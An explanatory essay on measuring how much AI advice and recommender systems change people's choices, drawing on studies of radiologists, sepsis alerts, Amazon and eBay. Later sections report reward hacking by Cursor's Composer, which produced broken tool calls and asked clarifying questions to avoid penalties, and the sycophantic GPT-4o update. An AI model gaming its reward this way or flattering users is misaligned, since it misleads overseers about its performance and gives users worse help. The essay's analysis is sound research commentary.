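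The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people accept advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure for each error they flagged. Some may have suspected an error and let it stand to save work. Without the suggestion, they would have had to look up the figure anyway, so the suggestion could change their answer even if it didn't convince them.

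### Asking before the advice appears

The simplest way to learn what people were already inclined to choose is to ask them before the system shows its forecast. No other method gives an initial answer for each person and product. But people may feel committed to an answer once they have written it down.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of giving AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool the company was considering using. Eleven of them saw the tool's verdicts together with the image. The other eight entered a provisional diagnosis before seeing the verdicts, and could then change their answers.

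Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the tool's on 91% of findings in the group that saw its verdicts immediately and 89% in the group that answered first. These rates are high mostly because dogs rarely have many of the 33 findings. The tool flagged only 11% of findings as present, and every answer on the form defaulted to "no", so a radiologist who clicked nothing would have matched the tool 89% of the time.

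Radiologists who answered before seeing the tool's output later changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the tool. In 47 of those changes, they added a finding the tool had flagged. About 1,160 of the answers concerned flagged findings, so the 47 additions raised agreement on those findings by about four percentage points.

| When the radiologists answered | Share of flagged findings they marked as present |
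|---|---|
| Before seeing the tool's verdict | About 61% |
| After seeing it, with a chance to revise | 65% |
| With the verdict on screen from the start | 71% |

In the group that answered first, the tool was responsible for about 4 of every 65 acceptances. In the group that saw the verdict immediately, it was responsible for about 10 of every 71, if we use the first group's provisional answers as the baseline. If the company measured revisions and then launched a version that shows the verdict immediately, it would therefore underestimate the tool's influence. These estimates are rough because the groups contained different people and the gap between 65% and 71% is only weakly significant (p = .07 in a one-sided test).

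The radiologists who answered first also behaved as if they had made up their minds. They were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool, and they rated the tool as less useful. So people who are asked first anchor on their own answer instead of the system's. Asking first may also change that answer, because people may think harder than they otherwise would when they have to commit to a forecast, or enter the first thing that comes to mind when they know advice is coming.

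Anchoring made little difference to the radiologists' accuracy across all findings, which was 91% in one group and 90% in the other. On findings where experts seldom disagree, the radiologists who saw the tool's verdicts immediately were right more often than the others when the tool was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

Fogliato and colleagues also measured influence without relying on first answers. The tool flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Findings at 59% and 60% should look much alike, so a sudden jump in radiologists' diagnoses at 60% suggests that they were responding to the flag. The jump was 24 points for radiologists who saw the flags at once, but it was also 11 points for those who answered first and rarely revised their answers after seeing the flags. Unless those few revisions happened to cluster around 60%, most of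 the 11-point jump must come from differences between the findings on either side. The 13-point gap between the groups is a safer estimate of the flag's influence than the 24 points a company would get from its own log.

*Advice as a form of social influence* (Rader, Larrick and Soll, 2017) reviews evidence that advice makes people more accurate, but by less than it could. In five other studies, the same researchers compared people who made an estimate before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. Those who received it first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it.

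This result came from a different task than the X-ray results, which it appears to contradict. A radiologist can only accept or reject a flag, whereas someone estimating a quantity can start from the advice and then adjust away from it. The buyer's order for toasters, for example, moved halfway to the recommendation but didn't count as accepted. So showing the advice first could raise the acceptance rate for forecasts of whether something will rise or fall and lower it for orders.

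### Hiding the advice from some people

Researchers can compare people who see the advice with people who don't. Nobody has to answer twice, so nobody is already committed to a first answer when they see the advice. The comparison also shows how much of the acceptance is due to the advice. In Suresh and colleagues' animal task, people matched the recommendation 50.7% of the time when it was hidden and 84.4% when they saw it.

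The difference is 33.7 points. If nobody moved away from a recommendation they would otherwise have matched, the advice produced about 40% of the matches (33.7 out of 84.4), and the other 60% would have happened without it. But 15.6% of answers differed from the visible recommendation. If all of those answers would have matched it without the advice, the advice produced 49.3 of the 84.4 points (33.7 + 15.6), or 58%. The true share is therefore between 40% and 58%, and probably near 40%, because people rarely drop an answer that an adviser supports.

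The share also depends on whether the recommendation was right.

| Task and recommendation | Matched when hidden | Matched when shown | Share of matches the advice can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, right | 59.4% | 90.7% | 35% |
| Animals, wrong | 42.0% | 78.1% | 46% |
| Crowds, right | 72.3% | 90.4% | 20% |
| Crowds, wrong | 28.6% | 64.6% | 56% |

When the recommendation was right, people had often reached the same answer by themselves, so the advice was responsible for a smaller share of their correct answers than of their mistakes. It changed at least a quarter of their answers overall. With half the recommendations wrong by design, participants were slightly less accurate on animals with the advice than without it (56.3% against 58.7%) and much less accurate on crowds (62.9% against 71.9%).

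How the system presents its recommendation also affects the result. The 84.4% and 77.5% are averages over three displays. One showed only the recommendation, one also offered short videos about the model, and one made people watch the videos. On crowds, participants who had to watch the videos agreed with the model eight percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. A baseline measured with the recommendation hidden doesn't depend on the display, so a company can use it to compare displays.

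Like pass-through in the pension study, the result is only an average, so the buyer's vendor might learn that the system caused 40% of acceptances but not whether umbrellas or heaters were among them. The comparison also assumes that people work the same way without advice. A radiologist who knows that no tool will check her may look at the X-ray for longer, and one who depends on the tool may do worse without it than she did before it arrived.

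### Predicting the choice from past behaviour

A company that can neither ask people for their choices before showing them recommendations nor hide the recommendations might predict what each person would have chosen from her past choices. For example, it could train a model on a buyer's forecasts from the years before it installed the system, and count her acceptance of a recommendation as a switch only if the model predicts that she would have made a different forecast.

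Errors in predicting what a person would have chosen look like influence. The buyer in the earlier example ignores the system and matches it on 620 of 1,000 products. Suppose the model predicts her own forecast correctly for 85% of products, and its errors are unrelated to the system's. It wrongly predicts that she would have disagreed with the system on 15% of the 620 matches, so the system gets credit for 93 switches that never happened. It also wrongly predicts that she would have agreed on 57 of the 380 overrides. Subtracting those leaves the system with credit for a net 36 changes, though it caused none.

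If the model learns from the same sales history as the system, its errors may not be independent of the system's. It may predict that the buyer would have reached the system's forecast on her own, which hides any real influence the system had. The same happens if the model's training data include forecasts she made after she started using the system.

Past behaviour can also be a poor guide to unusual cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested an AI system that recommends fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. In the hospital records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations matched what doctors had given 67.6% of the time for fluids and 90.5% for vasopressors, so they matched on both at least 58% of the time. A hospital could reasonably conclude that doctors would have made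 most of the recommended choices without the advice.

The researchers then gave six complicated cases to 228 critical-care physicians, who each decided one case without advice. Only 8.0% of them chose the plan the system recommended. The physicians had slightly more plans to choose from than the system did, but that can't explain a gap this large. The records describe ordinary patients well, but the researchers had chosen cases where treatment was not obvious.

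### Influence that looks like an override

The same experiment found that advice can change a decision even when no one accepts it. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those without advice, so the advice could account for about 70% of these acceptances. The rate rose by a similar amount whether the recommendation was good or poor.

Sivaraman and colleagues also looked at plans one step away from the recommended one, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose one of these neighbouring plans 25.5% of the time without advice and 38.8% with it. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. The rise for poor recommendations could be chance (p = .09), but the effect of advice clearly differed between poor and good recommendations.

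Physicians who saw the recommendation picked a treatment that a panel of experts rated as optimal in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. That difference may be due to chance (p = .077), but the physicians who saw the recommendation clearly did much better than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. Sivaraman and colleagues think that doubting a recommendation led some physicians to reconsider the patient and settle on a modified plan. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder or look at the case again.

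A log would record those modified plans as overrides. If the hospital rewarded the system only for acceptance, the system would get no credit for advice that helped a doctor find a better treatment. A scoring rule that counted every neighbouring plan as influence would give the system too much credit, because unaided physicians chose such a plan a third of the time.

Acceptance is even harder to interpret when the advice is about what to avoid. Another group of physicians saw a list of treatments that the system had flagged as risky. When the list was poor advice, physicians who saw it chose a listed treatment 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians. About 96% of choices therefore complied with the list, but about 85% would have done so without it. The list changed the remaining 11% or so, often by steering physicians away from good treatments.

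### When earlier advice shaped the prior inclination

All these methods assume that there is some view the system hasn't affected, which becomes doubtful once people have used the system for a while. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people sort images of tissue samples by whether they contained more dark cells or more light ones, supposedly to diagnose an invented disease. An AI system labelled most samples correctly but was always wrong on one type, which had a 40% to 60% split. People could see the right answer if they looked carefully, and those working without the AI rarely got it wrong.

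In the third experiment, 98 participants sorted 40 samples with the AI and then 40 without it, while another 99 did the reverse. The table shows how often they gave the AI's wrong answer on the 40/60 samples.

| Participants | Wrong on the 40/60 samples |
|---|---|
| Working alone, before using the AI | 7% |
| Working with the AI, as their first task | 37% |
| The same people after the researchers switched it off | 33% |

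If a hospital measured the AI's influence by switching it off for a week, its staff would make almost the same mistakes without it, and the hospital might conclude that 33 of every 37 mistakes were the staff's own. A comparison with people who had never used the AI would put that number at only 7. The two numbers would differ because using the AI had already changed what the staff would choose without seeing its advice.

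People also carried the AI's error over to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Those who had worked with the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five such samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it. Practising alone first did not protect people. Their error rate still rose from 7% to 37% once the AI's labels appeared, even though about 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

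The influence faded more in the second experiment, which had 199 other participants. Errors fell from 35% with the AI to 18% after its removal, still well above the 5% among people who had never used it. Each experiment took place in a single session on an invented task, so it can't show how long the effect would last in a radiologist with years of training. People could also learn something true from an AI, in which case they would keep making better choices after it was gone.

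A buyer's prior inclination can mean what she would forecast today if the system's answer were missing from her screen, or what she would forecast if she had never used the system. Suppose she learned from it three years ago that demand for heaters rises whenever a rival shop closes. Today's recommendation adds nothing because she already knows this, but the earlier ones still improve her forecasts. The vendor could fairly claim some credit for that, just as it would have to accept some blame if the lesson were false. Hiding today's forecast measures only what that forecast contributes. To measure the effect of earlier recommendations, the chain would need buyers who had never used the system, and would have to keep some of them from using it for as long as the comparison lasted.

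## How much of the activity credited to deployed recommenders would have happened anyway?

Few companies will withhold a recommender from customers for years to measure what it adds. They do log every visit, though, and the easiest way to estimate the recommender's effect from those logs is to count clicks on recommendations. By 2015, roughly 10–30% of online shops' activity and revenue had been attributed to recommenders this way. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) asked how much of it would have happened without them.

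They give the example of a shopper who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a winter hat listed beside them. The visit to the hat's page is credited to the recommender. But someone who is buying gloves may well want a hat too, and might have searched for one a minute later. Amazon builds its "Customers who bought this also bought" list from this kind of shared demand. The better the list reflects what people want, the more of its clicks will come from people who would have found the product anyway.

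Sharma and colleagues call clicks that would have happened anyway *convenience clicks*, because the link only saved the shopper some effort. *Causal clicks* would not have happened without the recommendation. A convenience click is the shopping equivalent of acceptance without switching.

### A rush of visitors to one page

The researchers used browsing records from people who had installed the Bing Toolbar in Internet Explorer and agreed to share their history. The records covered 23.4 million visits by 2.1 million users to 1.38 million Amazon products between September 2013 and May 2014. A code in each web address showed how the visitor had arrived, so the researchers could separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, such as those from a search. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations, with just under 30% for books and over half for shoes and clothing.

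Sharma and colleagues could not switch the recommendations off, so they looked for days when visits to one product surged while interest in the products listed beside it stayed the same. The numbers below are invented but match the study's averages.

On an ordinary day, 100 people visit the page for a pair of gloves, and 12 of them click a recommendation for a hat. Nobody can tell how many of the 12 would have found the hat anyway. Then a television presenter wears the gloves, and 1,100 people visit the page. Direct visits to the hat's page don't change, so the number of people who were going to look at the hat anyway presumably hasn't changed either. Clicks from the gloves to the hat rise from 12 to 42. The 30 extra clicks come from 1,000 extra visitors who had no plans to look at the hat, so the recommendation draws in about 3% of such people. At that rate, it would have drawn in about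 3 of the 100 visitors on the ordinary day, and the other 9 clicks would have happened anyway.

In symbols, the number of clicks on the recommendation is

$$r = \rho(v - v') + \sigma v'$$

where $v$ is the number of visitors to the gloves, $v'$ is the number who were already going to look at the hat, $\rho$ is the chance that the recommendation draws in someone who wasn't, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which the already interested visitors use the link. If $v'$ stays fixed while $v$ jumps, the second term drops out of the change, and $\rho = \Delta r / \Delta v$.

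The method fails if demand for both products rises together. The writer George Saunders appeared on the television show *The Colbert Report* in January 2013 to promote his book *Tenth of December*, and Amazon listed his other books beside it. Many people who clicked on those books had probably just become interested in Saunders and would have searched for them anyway.

Sharma and colleagues found 4,774 surges in traffic to 4,126 products. They counted a day as a surge if a product had at least ten different visitors and at least five times its median traffic, its traffic the day before and its average over the previous week. They dropped any surge in which direct visits to a recommended product had varied over the week by more than 30% of the surge's size, which left 4,314. Most surges led to no clicks on recommendations, so the researchers pooled the data. The recommendations drew in about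 3% of the extra visitors. At that rate, they had caused no more than about a quarter of recommendation clicks in the week before each surge, and at least 75% would probably have happened anyway.

### How firm is the 75%?

Sharma and colleagues regard a quarter as an upper limit for two reasons. First, the calculation applies the 3% to every visitor on an ordinary day, including those who were already going to look at the hat. If nine of 100 visitors were, the rate should apply only to the other 91, and the recommendation caused about 2.7 clicks instead of 3. Second, the method estimates the effect of removing one product's recommendations while the rest of the site stays the same. If Amazon removed all its recommendations, people would get used to searching and would find more products on their own.

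The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that people who arrive in a rush respond to recommendations as ordinary visitors do. Someone who saw the gloves on television may look at them and leave. If ordinary visitors with no plans for a hat clicked on it 6% of the time, the recommendation would have caused about half of the 12 clicks. Sharma and colleagues found that surges brought in more people than usual with a strong interest in that type of product, and that the products were more popular than average and included a disproportionate number of ebooks. They found no sign that discounts or Christmas shopping explained the result, though they could check past prices for only 30 products.

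The steady-demand rule may also lower the estimate, because it favours products whose recommendations attract few visitors. But when the researchers relaxed the rule almost entirely, the rate rose only to about 4%, and that figure includes surges in demand for both products at once.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, and Sharma and colleagues compare their result with one from 2012, in which Belluf and colleagues randomly assigned 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site to see recommendations or not for a month. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. On Amazon, a quarter of the 30% of traffic that came through recommendations is roughly 8% of all traffic. Adding that 8% to the other 92% is an increase of nearly 9%, which is at the top of the trial's range.

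The match is reassuring, but some of it may be coincidence. The sites and years were different, and the Amazon figure extends a result about one list to every kind of recommendation on the site, including personalised ones. The browsing records also didn't identify purchases, so the figure is for page views rather than sales. In an older trial on a mobile game platform, which Sharma and colleagues also describe, Jannach and Hegelich estimated that personalised recommendations could have raised sales by up to 3.6%. They used an earlier period as the baseline without recommendations, so other changes may have affected the comparison.

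The Amazon figures are more than a decade old, so the 75% can't be assumed to hold for a modern streaming service or shop. A later experiment also suggests that clicks may not capture all the effects of recommendations. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a pre-registered field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which recommendations changed what people believed about films and led them to look for more information. If someone reads about a film because the site recommended it, then searches for it by name a week later, a log would record only a direct visit. The Amazon method treats direct visits as a sign of demand that recommendations haven't affected, so it would miss this influence. The 75% is therefore an estimate about clicks, and recommendations could influence a larger share of people's viewing than the remaining 25% implies.

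### Paying for people who were already coming

For an advertiser, the same mistake costs money. Search engines sell ads above their ordinary results and charge for each click. Suppose the buyer's chain pays 50p a click for an ad that appears when someone searches for the chain's name. If 10,000 people click on it and 1,000 of them buy something, at a profit of £8 each, the chain's report shows £8,000 earned for £5,000 spent. But a free link to the same shop appears just below the ad, and 9,900 of these people would have clicked on that instead. The ad brought in 100 extra visitors and about ten extra purchases, worth £80 in profit.

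*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) measured this for search ads in a series of large field experiments at eBay. Ads that appeared when people searched for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Returns from paid search overall were a fraction of non-experimental estimates. People search for things they are about to buy, so those who click on an ad would spend more than others even if the ad did nothing.

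Ads on searches that didn't include eBay's name influenced new and infrequent customers. But most of the advertising money went on frequent customers, and the ads didn't change what they bought, so the average return was negative. A little-known shop might gain more from the same ads than eBay did.

### Predictions made from a doctor's own orders

A recommender can repeat a person's decision without access to their draft answer. In hospitals, the patient record it uses may already reflect the doctor's opinion through the tests and drugs she has ordered.

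Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, point to troponin, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect a heart attack. A model can learn that patients who have the test are at higher risk and predict well, but the doctor who ordered the test doesn't need its predictions. They also cite a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts survived longer, on average, than patients who had normal counts but were tested at unusual hours. Someone being worried enough to order a test in the middle of the night was a worse sign than an abnormal result.

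To test how well a model can predict outcomes from such clues, the researchers trained one on billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records show that a test took place but not its result. The model used each patient's basic details and first-day charges. The researchers compared it with published models that used full medical records, including notes, vital signs and test results. The table gives each model's *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

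| Outcome | Billing records only | Full medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model has to beat the middle column before anyone claims it can guide doctors' decisions about individual patients. That seems a sensible minimum, but the results don't show that the full-record models were copying doctors, since a model with test results could reach a similar score without copying them. The gap for deaths is also larger than it looks, because the full-record model put 5% of the pairs in the wrong order and the billing model 11%. Much of the billing model's success also came from patients' basic details, such as age, which have nothing to do with a doctor's suspicions.

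Whether a prediction only repeats what someone already knows also depends on who receives it. A risk score based on a doctor's orders adds little for that doctor, but it could be new information for a manager planning next week's beds.

### Sepsis alerts before and after the first test

The timing of the orders allows a stricter test. Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to many American hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis throughout a stay. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked the model's first version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers treated the first of these orders as a sign that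 someone already suspected sepsis.

The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge counted. It fell to 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria counted, and to 0.47, no better than guessing, when only scores from before the first order counted. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 79% of sepsis patients using every score up to discharge and 20% using only those from before the first order.

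Some of that fall has nothing to do with copying doctors. Less information is available early in a stay. The researchers also used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, so a patient whom nobody suspected could have several days of scores, while one whom doctors treated quickly had only a few hours. The highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, which makes any model look less accurate. To allow for the lack of early data, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no orders, only information such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the extra fall of 0.06 is the better measure of how much it depended on doctors' orders.

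In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different ways of working and reported benefits. The model could help patients even if it only repeats a doctor's suspicion, since an alert might remind a busy doctor who has ordered a test to check the result.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and it does much better on the same test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tests the new version on 198,494 visits in another system, with the scores hidden from clinicians.

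| Study and model | AUROC in the main analysis | AUROC before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues, Epic version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Kamran and colleagues, simple model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Wong and colleagues, Epic version 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues, Epic version 2, scores hidden | 0.89 | 0.75 (before the first lactate test) |

In the study by Wong and colleagues, clinicians saw the new version's alerts, which could have made the model look more accurate. The definition of sepsis in both 2026 studies requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it is small, because the rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived and the hospitals already used the old version's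 alerts.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores. Their model did as well before the first culture or antibiotic order as it did overall, but they dated the start of sepsis from the culture or antibiotics, so a cut-off at those orders probably removed few scores and was a weak test. The fall in AUROC to 0.75 before the first lactate test is more worrying. But another measure, which reflects how many flagged patients had sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off. That could happen if the cut-off left a smaller group in which sepsis was more common, and then the two AUROCs wouldn't be directly comparable. Together, the two studies suggest that the new version is not mainly repeating doctors' suspicions, though their results differ on how much it relies on them.

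### Where a click differs from a forecast

Amazon's list, eBay's ads and Epic's first model all got credit for choices people would have made anyway, as the buyer's system did with umbrellas. A shop's recommendations can match what people would have done anyway much more often than those in laboratory studies, because the shop's recommender learns from its customers' own habits.

When the buyer switches to the system's forecast, the sales figures show whether the switch helped her. A visit to a hat's page has no right answer to check against, so a causal click shows only that the shopper went to a page she wouldn't otherwise have visited. She may be glad she saw the hat, or she may have looked at it instead of a scarf she would have liked better. The shop might count the visit as a success either way. A convenience click doesn't change which page she reaches, but it saves her a search, which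 she might value more than an extra page.

A sepsis diagnosis can be right or wrong, but its timing also matters. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. An alert at nine can therefore help even if the doctor would have suspected sepsis on her own at noon. In that case, the alert's contribution is the time gained. In Wong and colleagues' study, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first order, depending on the hospital. Patients gain that time only if someone acts on the alert, and 74% to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis.

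Even that right answer partly depends on what doctors decided. A patient whom nobody treated for an infection can't count as a sepsis case under the definition that requires a culture and antibiotics. If the model flagged a real case that every doctor missed, the evaluation would count it as a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues also trained their copy of the model on that definition, so training would have penalised it for flagging such a case.

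## What does a model learn when accepted advice is its reward?

Dutta and colleagues' sepsis model learned from a definition of sepsis that depended partly on doctors' decisions. Some developers go further and reward a model whenever users accept its recommendations.

### A reward for pressing Tab

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in model called Tab. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what she will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on these responses. The company releases a new version, records which suggestions users accept and reject, adjusts the model and releases it again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handles over 400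 million requests a day.

In their illustration, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets 0 if it shows nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward learns to show those suggestions and withhold the rest. The real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion, but the company says the core idea is the same. The company wants a high accept rate because unwanted suggestions distract people.

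Suppose Tab could offer a programmer two suggestions. One is the line she was about to type, which she would accept 90% of the time. The other fixes a bug she hasn't noticed, and she would accept it only 20% of the time because she usually wouldn't see why it was needed.

| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward if shown | Expected reward if not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line she was about to type | 90% | 0.65 | 0 |
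| A fix for a bug she hasn't noticed | 20% | −0.05 | 0 |

The model learns to show the line and never to show the fix. Suppose the line takes four seconds to type, the bug would take up an hour of her time next week, and reading and dismissing a suggestion takes five seconds. Showing the line saves her about three seconds on average (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5). Showing the fix saves her almost twelve minutes (0.2 × 3,600 − 0.8 × 5).

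A lower threshold would let the model show the fix, but the fix would still rank below the line. With rewards of 0.85 and −0.15, the model would show anything with over a 15% chance of acceptance. The fix would earn 0.05 on average and the line 0.75. The programmer would also see many more suggestions with a 15% to 25% chance of acceptance, and most of those wouldn't be bug fixes.

The difficulty is that a suggestion can earn acceptance in two ways. Let $h$ be the chance that it matches what the programmer was going to type, and $s$ the chance that she accepts it when it doesn't. If she always accepts a match, then

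$$p = h + (1-h)s$$

Suppose $h$ is 20% and $s$ is 10%, so she accepts 28% of suggestions. Training could raise that to 46% by doubling $h$ to 40%, which means guessing her next line more often. It could also do so by raising $s$ to 32.5%, which means making more than three times as many suggestions that she accepts but wouldn't have typed herself. The reward is the same in both cases, but the share of accepted suggestions she wouldn't have typed anyway is 13% in the first and 57% in the second.

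### What Tab is for

One reply is that Tab does what its makers intended. Jain and colleagues describe it as a system that predicts the programmer's next action, and say it should suggest nothing when nobody could know what she will do next. By that standard the bug fix is a bad suggestion, and she could look for bugs with a different tool. Saving her typing is also useful. If she accepts 500 suggestions a day and each saves two seconds, she gains about 17 minutes.

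Acceptance seems like the right reward for Tab, because an accepted line contributes by saving the programmer typing time. It would be a poor reward for a tool meant to improve the code. Tab's accept rate also does not measure how much code programmers would not have written without it.

According to Jain and colleagues, the newly trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher accept rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and they would accept about 25, so rejections would fall from 75 to 54. This is an improvement, because programmers get as many useful suggestions as before with fewer interruptions.

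The figures don't show which suggestions programmers accepted or whether anybody finished their work sooner. The old model's 25 might have included three fixes for unnoticed bugs, and the new model's 25 might have easy lines in their place.

Acceptance also depends on things unrelated to what a suggestion adds. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, point out that accepting a suggestion can be interpreted as preferring it to no suggestion. They trained a model on real usage records to predict acceptance, then used it to rank suggestions for programming problems. The highest-ranked suggestion often ended within the first few lines of the solution, although the median solution was seven lines long. If each line independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, and she accepts a suggestion only when every line is, she accepts a one-line suggestion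 90% of the time and a seven-line one 48% of the time. A model that maximised acceptance would therefore stop early. That may be why Cursor's real reward takes the size of a suggestion into account.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. This may be partly because some developers get better suggestions. But if some people accept more often out of habit, a model trained on acceptance will learn to show them more suggestions, whether or not those suggestions help them more.

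### Edits that survive

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that turns users' responses into a reward and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. They compared versions in an A/B test, giving each version to a different group of users.

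| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These measures are better than counting key presses. An edit that a programmer accepts and then deletes ten minutes later counts as a success under acceptance but not under persistence. If the company assigned users at random, programmers who would have written the same code themselves should be equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the difference between versions.

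But the test compares two versions of Composer and has no group that worked without it. The new version could have raised persistence by writing better code or code closer to what the programmer already had in mind. Like the rule that credits advice when it is accepted and right, persistence excludes many of the failures but still counts successes that would have happened anyway.

| Edit | Does it stay? | What it adds |
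|---|---|---|
| Routine code that the programmer would have written the same way | Yes | The time it saves |
| A fix for a bug she hadn't noticed | Yes | The fix |
| Code with a hidden fault, which nobody reads | Yes, until someone finds the fault | Less than nothing |
| A failed attempt that leads her to a better design | No | The better design |

For an agent like Composer, the time saved may be most of the benefit. A programmer who asks for a new web page has already decided she wants it, but building it herself might take a day, so it is reasonable to credit Composer with a persistent edit even though the idea was hers. The bias matters more for choices within the task. Suppose she asks for a database that suits the job badly. An agent that uses it without comment will probably produce an edit that persists. An agent that recommends another database may produce a better result, but it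 may also irritate her.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer learned to earn reward without helping. One involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. The company originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

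The other, subtler exploit was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse option. The rate of edits would have fallen sharply if the company had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

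In Tab's illustration, showing nothing earns 0, more than the −0.05 for showing the bug fix. Composer had a similar safe option in asking clarifying questions. Any reward with such an option will steer a model away from cases where users are likely to reject its work, which may include those where they most need help.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to get away with when the users are real, because people who are trying to get something done complain, and their complaints work something like bug reports. This seems true of broken tool calls, but it is much less reassuring about suggestions that repeat what people already intended, because nobody complains about those.

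### Thumbs up for agreement

Tab has to work out the programmer's intentions from her code. A chatbot often doesn't need to, because users tell it what they think.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

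OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

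The checks before release had the same weakness. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model because users had responded well. If people rate agreement highly, a test based on their ratings will not reveal that training on those ratings has made the model sycophantic.

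This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part. A cleaner test would train two models that differed only in that signal.

OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people eventually find out the advice was bad, but less with advice about a quarrel between friends, where they may never find out.

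### Why echoing is cheap

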